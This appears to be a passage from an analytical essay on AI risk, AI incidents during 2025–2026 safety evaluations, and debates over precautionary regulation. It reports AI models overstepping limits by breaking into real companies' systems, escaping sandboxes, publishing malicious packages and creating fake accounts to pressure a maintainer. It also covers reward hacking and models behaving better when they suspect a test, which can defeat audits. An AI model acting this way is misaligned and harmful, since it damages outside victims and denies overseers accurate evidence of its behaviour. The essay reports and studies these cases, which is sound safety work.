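The three routes break different conditions. In the table, "holds" means that people could still rely on the condition if that route became a real danger, and "disputed" means that whether they could depends on one of the disagreements above.

| Condition | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Progress too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive their errors and can try again | Fails once a takeover succeeds | Disputed: people survive, but may lose the power to change course | Holds for most errors, but not for the worst weapons or a lasting dictatorship |
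| They notice the harm soon | Disputed: weak AIs may give themselves away, while capable ones may hide | Disputed: the decline may be subtle, or people may protest early | Holds for sudden harms, but not for those that take decades to appear |
| They can trace the harm to its cause | Disputed: developers can study a failed attempt, but understand AI poorly | Fails: changes in work, culture and politics all mix together | Fails when many technologies change at once |
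| They can correct the error faster than the harm grows | Fails if one agent can take over alone; disputed if attempts are months apart | Holds at first, while people still have enough influence | Fails for slow institutions, unless AI can speed them up |
| Small trials resemble full-scale use | Disputed: this is the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics | Fails: one firm's experience can't show what happens when every firm uses AI | Holds for many single technologies, if there is time for a trial |

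## How well have developers learned from AI failures so far?

AI developers have already had several serious but recoverable failures. These cases provide some evidence on whether people notice AI errors in time, find their cause and correct them, at least when the models are too weak to take over.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote, including bad ideas, and it could also encourage anger or rash decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

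Trial and error rarely goes much better than this. Anyone who chatted with the model could see the fault, so OpenAI knew about it within days. It could switch back because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. But OpenAI had released the update even though some of its testers said the model felt slightly off, because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. None of those measurements covered flattery. OpenAI later promised to add some that did, and to hold back future releases over bad behaviour even when the other measurements were good.

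Flattery became less common but didn't disappear. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them. Developers face commercial pressure not to reduce flattery, since people tend to like it. Enough users missed GPT-4o that OpenAI brought it back.

### Claude models in real companies' systems

The failures of 2026 took much longer to come to light. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine and find hidden information. In one partner's exercises, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes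 what four models did with that access.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by accident, then broke into an outside organisation's systems | It used up its computing budget |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and downloaded user data | The company's server stopped responding |
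| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model realised the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic started looking for these four incidents on July 23, 2026. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it did so because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar failure, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three of the incidents the next day, the earliest of which dated from April. Its search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that had internet access, including one from January that it didn't find until August. A later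 search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

The models made no attempt to hide what they were doing, and the evidence was in Anthropic's own records the whole time, so someone only had to look at the records to fix the delay. This case is less reassuring about a model that does try to hide what it is doing.

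Anthropic's first diagnosis was also partly wrong. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it took some comfort from the fact that the internal research model had stopped. But when researchers reran that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was mostly luck.

They also questioned Mythos 5's apparent belief that it was in a simulation. When shown the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the model judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, it had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks the incidents involved recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

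It couldn't find a single root cause. One possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could cheat on. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's incident, the model attacked the imitation Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while Anthropic's ordinary models never did. So flawed training can produce this kind of behaviour. It is less clear whether it did so in Mythos 5, because biased reasoning didn't become more common as that model was trained.

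Anthropic had seen and published milder forms of both faults in earlier models. Its checks before release did not reveal anything this severe, because nobody had tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The small errors that are supposed to precede a big one had occurred, but people misjudged how severe the fault could become.

The test environments were quick and fairly easy to fix. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. Partners who test models without the usual safeguards now have to check that the environment is sealed and the exercise is solvable. They also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than state that there is no internet access, which may turn out to be false. Anthropic believes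 that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

### The same failure at other organisations

Isolation alone isn't enough, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026 after deliberately giving models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI (2026) found the attempt did no real-world harm.

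AISI published a report on August 4 and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By the start of October, it was ready to resume most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). In simulated versions of AISI's exercise, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the problem especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but found similar results in models from several developers.

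Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and might have gone on missing them otherwise. That disclosure seems to have helped detection more than any company's routine checks did. Airlines benefit from the same kind of sharing, but they also have investigators whose job is to find out what went wrong.

### Did the faults come back?

Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation and tested eight models in it. It also gave the models ordinary coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The newest models are at the bottom of the table.

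| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to escape the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second column of figures improves fairly steadily, but the first doesn't. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and early or finished versions of both had broken into real systems. Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model, so much of the later improvement in the hacking exercise may be a return to normal. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order, because the results depend on how an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

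A later test was more encouraging. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%, so the improvement isn't confined to one model.

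Reward hacking has a longer history, and corrections to it haven't always lasted. Late in the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, Anthropic discovered that the model was cheating on its tasks and started building tools to catch this. A year later the tools worked well enough that the company noticed similar signs in another model and discarded three days of training. But by the spring of 2026 it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some flawed tasks stayed in use after the monitors flagged them because human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

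Anthropic could correct any one of these tasks once it knew about the flaw, but new flaws appeared faster than reviewers could deal with them. Trial and error fails in this way when a harm grows faster than the response to it.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

The fall from 39% to 3.1% was measured in tests, and models may behave differently in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The gap exists partly because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work, and partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

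In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). Anthropic looked inside the model and found signs in 43% of its audit records that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the choices got better or worse as a result. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Chinese models can recognise tests too.

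A falling rate of bad behaviour may mean that the model behaves better everywhere, or that it has become better at telling when it is being tested. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 breaks the rules in 39% of the scenarios where it doesn't suspect a test, the same rate as Mythos 5, but never breaks them when it does suspect one. If it suspects a test in 92% of scenarios, its overall rate is 0.08 × 39%, or 3.1%. A model that had improved everywhere could have the same overall rate.

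This doesn't mean the pessimistic explanation is right. A model can consider that a task might be a test without believing it, and a model that also considers this during 96% of its real work can't use the suspicion to tell tests from real work. AISI's figure covers only tests, so it doesn't show whether the model could tell them apart.

Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour either. In the rebuilt hacking exercise, the newest Claude models took severely harmful actions only when they had said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed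 the results a lot, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. This makes AISI's finding more worrying than a general suspicion of tests would be, because a model that suspects an alignment test in particular has a good idea of what the testers want to see.

The simplest way to tell the two explanations apart is to look only at the runs in which the model shows no sign of suspicion, either in its written reasoning or internally. In the example above, 1,000 scenarios would include 80 such runs. A reckless model would break the rules in about 31 of them, and a well-behaved one in two or three. So even a small number of such runs could be informative, although the scenarios that don't look like tests may also be the ones that offer the least temptation.

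Researchers could also change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. At one point in its run, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before, and gave up its original plan only when the evidence was unambiguous. What Mythos 5 said about its surroundings had little to do with what it did. The same experiment on Mythos 5.2 would show whether that model still behaves well when it thinks nobody is testing it.

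The best evidence would come from real use, where a model has no test to recognise. OpenAI has started to track the difference between its tests and real use. If a model breaks rules as rarely in ordinary work as in tests, people can be much more confident that it has improved. But this comparison depends on noticing rule-breaking in ordinary work, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

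Until such evidence exists, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes everything as simulated, because Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that real people would get hurt.

### The case for catching and fixing

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* made a considered case for trial and error in 2025, before any of the company's models had broken into a real company. It compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling. The child will almost certainly miss if the gutters are open, but will hit some pins if there are bumpers along the lane. The essay accepts that researchers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to get it right from theory, but argues that they can still catch a misaligned model and fix it.

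Developers following this plan audit a model several times during training, using many largely independent methods, some for examining its behaviour and others for examining its internal workings. If they see a warning sign, they find the approximate cause, go back to a point in training before the problem arose, change something and try again. They release the model only when the warning signs have stopped, and then keep monitoring it. The essay's hypothesis is that this will usually take fairly few attempts, and that a model that passes these audits is very likely to be aligned.

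The plan can work only if existing training methods can produce an aligned model at least some of the time, and some known technique can reveal a dangerous model before it does unrecoverable harm. According to the essay, half a dozen good methods would be enough, even though no single one is reliable.

Combining several methods of detecting dangerous models works much better if the methods fail independently. If six independent methods each miss half of all dangerous models, a dangerous model gets past all six only 1.6% of the time. If one dangerous model in ten can recognise tests well enough to defeat every method, the figure rises to about 11%. Methods that examine a model's internal workings are especially valuable because they don't depend entirely on the model being unaware of the test.

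Repeated failures should also make a developer trust a final success less. Suppose that the audits miss one misaligned model in ten and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty does, the chance is about 66%, because there are many more misaligned models for the audits to miss. According to the essay, developers with only two or three methods could run into this problem after a handful of attempts.

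The record since then partly fits the plan. Throwing away three days of training was what the essay recommends, but the break-ins are harder to reconcile with it. The essay argued that thorough testing before release could have caught essentially every case of misalignment so far. This may still be true, because an exercise with no legitimate solution would probably have exposed the misalignment in Mythos 5, but nobody ran one until afterwards. The essay assumes that a suitable technique will exist, but developers also have to think of using it in time.

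Developers also need time to make repairs. Each new attempt may mean discarding an expensive training run while competitors move ahead, and according to the essay, the plan depends on competition and regulation giving developers as much time as they need. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model gave it a little more time.

The essay limits its claims to AI at about the level of a human expert. It predicts that both the training methods and the audits will become less reliable once models reason much better than people do, and the argument about a critical try also applies at that stage. The hope is that by then, AIs that have passed the audits will be doing much of the safety research themselves. A misaligned model that the earlier audits missed would then help design the tests for its successors.

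## Can safeguards come too early?

A developer who adds a safeguard before an AI fails has to guess how it will fail, but waiting for the failure may be too late. Critics of precaution argue that safeguards based on such guesses often do more harm than the failures would have done, and that a government can get most of the protection it wants in other ways.

### If every option is risky

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Under this version, a government must regulate whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the rule is expensive. Regulation creates plausible risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. For example, long drug trials protect some patients from bad drugs, but other patients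 die waiting for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Sunstein does not object to weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio Declaration's.

One of Sunstein's examples is a proposal to cut the arsenic allowed in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter standard would cost over $200 million a year. It might save more than a hundred lives a year, or as few as six. Researchers disagree about how much regulatory spending it takes to cause one death by lowering incomes, and Sunstein cites estimates of $7 million, $15 million and $50 million. On those figures, spending $200 million would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths.

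Comparing these numbers may also offer a way out of the paralysis. If the standard saves a hundred lives, it does more good than harm on all three estimates, and if it saves six, it does so only on the last. A regulator can distinguish these cases by naming a particular harm and estimating the deaths on both sides, but not by applying the strong principle, under which only the existence of a risk matters. Sunstein suggests revising the principle so that officials pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weigh them against the other risks, a comparison the case for early safeguards already needs.

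His objection is still a good warning about how people use the principle. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at the risks on one side. They notice vivid dangers more than dull ones, and they mind a new loss more than a benefit they never received. For example, during the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put them in more danger.

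When nobody can estimate the probabilities, some writers recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. But maximin can leave a tie. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, and it might also prevent an extinction that some other technology would have caused. If extinction is the worst case both with and without advanced AI, people have to go back to asking which option makes it more likely.

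### Rules written too soon

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that waits for conclusive data leaves people exposed to those risks, but acting early may entrench measures that don't work.

The argument from entrenchment also counts against early safeguards, because people come to depend on rules as well as on technologies. Companies hire staff to comply with a rule, and those that have already paid for compliance may be glad that it keeps out new competitors. The laws protecting Britain's small coal wagons lasted for decades in much this way.

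AI regulation may already have an example. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute more each time someone uses it, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make the thresholds less effective. They also point out that the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. By their account, AI agents went in one year from reliably completing programming tasks of under ten minutes to completing some of about half an hour, and they now handle much longer ones.

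A rule based on a poor guess about a danger does much less damage if the government can repeal it. Suppose a rule costs 5 a year and prevents harm worth 20 a year if its drafters have understood the danger, but there is only a 20% chance that they have.

- The rule stays for 20 years regardless: (0.2 × 300) − (0.8 × 100) = −20
- The government reviews it after two years and drops it if it is useless: (0.2 × 300) − (0.8 × 10) = 52

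The drafters know equally little in both cases, so the rule is a bad bet only because nobody can get rid of it.

A review helps only if someone can tell by then whether the rule works. Two years may be enough for a rule against a common kind of fraud. But a rare catastrophe probably won't happen within two years, whether or not the rule against it works. The objection is therefore most serious for rules against irreversible disasters, which are also the rules with the best case for coming early. Such a rule has to rest on a good explanation of how the disaster could happen, because officials won't be able to correct it from experience.

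The two mistakes in the evidence dilemma also differ in how permanent they are. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary safeguard, as Congress did in 2000 when it finally dropped its mistaken warning about saccharin, but it can't reverse a catastrophe by changing policy afterward.

### What people lose by waiting

Delay can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating and the country burned fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi use this price rise as a natural experiment, since households did not cause it. They find that people used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. The study later appeared in a journal as *The unintended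 effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021).

The comparison doesn't settle whether Japan made a mistake. The accident had already happened, so closing the other reactors couldn't save its victims. The deaths from higher prices need to be weighed against the deaths from any further accidents that the closures prevented, which are much harder to estimate. Deaths from the air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel would also add to the deaths from cold. The comparison also depends on whether the accident's toll includes deaths from the evacuation, which far outnumber those from radiation.

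Japan might have avoided some of the harm by helping people pay for heating. But officials would first have had to realise that a decision about reactors could kill someone in a cold flat hundreds of kilometres away. That link is hard to see because death certificates don't record electricity prices.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much larger claim about the cost of delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they have about 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence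 kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years of life.

In that model, the only choices are now and never. In the next one, people can wait while researchers make AI safer, but 2.5% of those still alive die each year of the delay. The table shows the best delay in several cases, calculated from Bostrom's formula.

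| Risk of extinction if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages in the top row are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. A long delay is worthwhile only if the risk starts high and waiting reduces it. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

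(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, this works out at about 19%. People following the model would therefore accept nearly a one-in-five chance of extinction.

The acceptable risk is sensitive to the death rate. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year and a third of the rate in the model. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are unlikely to die in the next few years. With a rate of 0.8%, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the 6% figure is a better guide to short delays than to long ones.

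Bostrom's more detailed models often recommend a pause of months or a few years. He would start it after developers have built a sufficiently capable AI, when they can test the actual system, but before they deploy it fully. He worries that an earlier pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help more. A pause could also drive research into military programmes or become a permanent ban. These are reasons to time a pause carefully, but not to put off preparing for one. A government needs to have legal authority and good tests ready if it wants to pause at the right moment.

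Bostrom acknowledges that the models leave out future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this alarming, since anyone who cares about future people has much more to lose from extinction. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. That seems reasonable, although a majority that votes to wait also decides for people who are too ill to wait, and their deaths would be permanent too. But survivors could end a delay that proved to be a mistake, while extinction would leave no one to correct it.

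### Restricting AI or strengthening society

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that humanity faces such a gamble. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain a tool that people can control without drastic policies. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call a policy extraordinary if it restricts people because of a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who wouldn't be directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. They argue that the more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs.

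Narayanan and Kapoor don't think estimates of AI risk can provide this justification. There is no series of past AI catastrophes to count, the way a car insurer counts past accidents, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Kapoor and Narayanan also consider restrictions on AI brittle. Governments could partly control the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for longer than that, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the government would keep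 demanding more as AI improved.

They give two examples from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would communicate in secret. It proposed compulsory back doors for officials and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and online shopping and banking came to rely on encryption.

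In the encryption case, officials badly underestimated the value of what they were restricting. But neither restriction became entrenched. Congress narrowed the one on bomb recipes before it became law, and the government gave up most of the one on encryption. Criminals with bomb recipes or secret messages can do terrible things, but the country survives and can change its laws afterwards, so the two cases are weak evidence about dangers that a country might not survive.

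Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. These programs have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, measures that help whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the damage.

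But resilience also requires acting early. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as taking action before harm occurs so that people can limit the damage. A company that starts screening its DNA orders after an attack is too late to prevent that attack. Mandatory screening has two of the three features of an extraordinary policy, because it guards against attacks that may never come and burdens companies that wouldn't carry them out. It is still easy to justify because it is fairly cheap and doesn't interfere with most research. This suggests that a policy's cost and intrusiveness matter more than whether it is precautionary.

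Restrictions can also give people time to become more resilient. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and defenders get it three months before attackers do. If they fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, about half will be gone when attackers get the model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help defenders in this way. But the extra time doesn't help if hospitals have no staff to fix the flaws, and so far governments have invested little in such work. The essay attributes this partly to the difficulty of getting anything through the American political system. It would be unfair to compare the restrictions governments actually impose with an ideal version of resilience.

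The larger problem is that resilience only works against harms that people can survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help find out whether it is. They expect a reckless AI to fail at low-stakes work, and its owners to shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The break-ins of 2026 only partly fit this expectation. The Claude models' recklessness did show up in tests, but Anthropic took months to notice some of the incidents.

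Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend some measures that might make a superintelligence harder to control, including open-weight releases, which promote competition and give more people the means to defend themselves. They want governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that changed course could stop only future releases, because nobody can recall models that are already out.

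### Who has to produce the evidence?

Adam Thierer defends what he calls permissionless innovation for technology in general. He thinks people should be free to try new things by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He argues that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best cases will never come about. He often cites the American internet, which grew rapidly in the 1990s under a government that mostly let companies take the lead. This is a good example of the benefits, but nobody fixed the network's known security flaws during that period.

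Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that those who want safeguards often can't meet such a burden, because companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the documents in court. If nobody requires companies to record and disclose problems, evidence may be missing only because nobody has written it down.

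Companies have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues describe how industries cast doubt on the science of tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run that company's campaign and later turned against it. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues see a warning sign in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, because it didn't disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies. A note added later said several authors had other affiliations, but the note didn't list them.

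This history is a good reason to ask who gains from waiting, but it can't show that a particular demand for evidence is wrong. People who oppose a false alarm will also say that the evidence is weak, and in the case of saccharin they were right.

A better argument, from Casper and colleagues, is that different rules need different amounts of evidence. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting requirements sooner, because they reduce that ignorance.

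They propose fifteen measures of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI. Even crude thresholds based on computing power are easier to defend for this purpose, because a badly chosen number would only make some company register unnecessarily. If the threshold determined who may release a model, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market.

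Process rules have drawbacks, though. Casper and colleagues call the harm from unnecessary registration practically negligible, which is fair for a form but less so for an independent risk assessment that a small developer has to pay for. Bostrom warns that box-ticking can crowd out real work on safety. Reports may also lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept this, but reply that supporters of evidence-based policy say they want lawmakers to respond to new information.

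They argue against Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, but the two sides agree on a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor also want transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and think these would help however AI develops. The harder disagreement will come if the reports point to a serious danger without proving it.

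## Which early safeguards does the argument support?

David Collingridge thought people have to make most early decisions about technology without knowing how serious the danger is, as when a government gets a worrying but inconclusive report. He didn't expect better forecasts to help much. Like Popper, he believed that nobody can prove a decision right in advance, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He defined these as decisions where people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and where the mistake imposes "only small costs" that they can soon eliminate (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

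Collingridge equated this with choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers often reduce his remedy to a search for errors. But he also recommended technologies that still perform tolerably when people make mistakes, and he wanted experts to be less dogmatic.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy thinks this undermines his advice. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could work out what monitoring the pollution would cost. A carmaker who wanted to follow Collingridge couldn't have known how much to spend on flexibility, or whether the mistakes would be serious enough to justify the expense. When a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible plan may be the better choice.

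Collingridge thought people could judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without knowing what will go wrong. An AI company can see, for instance, that a model kept on its own computers will be easier to withdraw than one whose weights it has published. But to judge what the extra flexibility is worth, people need at least a rough idea of the possible harm. Croy thinks they often have one. The electric car was new in 1990, but its effects were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908.

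Croy advises developing several alternatives while people know little, and making sure that some are easy to correct. This works well if a failure harms only those who chose the failed alternative, but badly for the most dangerous kinds of AI, because four careful developers can't make up for a fifth that publishes a model able to design a pandemic virus.

### Controls for risks that nobody understands yet

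Edward Parson ends *Social Control of Technological Risks* with proposals for cases where it is too dangerous to wait for better knowledge. He wants risk assessors to explore possibilities they can't yet establish by the usual scientific standards, including how people might want to use a new ability. To keep the speculation disciplined, they should state their uncertainty openly, in numbers if possible.

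Governments should also be willing to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need. These might restrict particular uses in advance, or even research likely to produce dangerous abilities. Parson's example is a gene-editing kit that cost about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of hobbyists can make new microbes at home, a government can hardly watch them all, so it has to step in earlier or, in his words, "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine".

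Such controls will often be wrong, so officials must be able to tighten them, loosen them or change what they cover. Parson would give more of this power to technical agencies. He recognises that companies might then lack a fair way to challenge decisions, and that elected politicians would lose some influence to experts. Still, he considers this a middle way between regulation that achieves little and calls for outright bans.

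### Four questions to ask about a safeguard

A government that adds a safeguard before the evidence is in may also be making a mistake, so Collingridge's advice applies to the safeguard as well as to the technology. Together with Croy's objection about the price, it suggests four questions:

1. What does the safeguard keep possible that would otherwise become impossible or much more expensive?
2. What does it cost if the danger isn't real?
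3. Who can lift it, and how easily?
4. Does it produce evidence about the danger?

A safeguard that nobody can lift may outlast its purpose, but if the company it restrains can lift it at will, it may be gone just when people need it.

The decision still requires an estimate of how likely and how bad the danger is, but the answers affect how reliable that estimate has to be. A rough guess can justify a safeguard that is cheap, informative and easy to lift, while an expensive, permanent one needs strong evidence or an extreme danger.

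### Disclosure and incident reports

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked a group of experts for advice. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and pre-release tests. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm from models already in use. Regulators could then deal with some of the problems under their existing powers.

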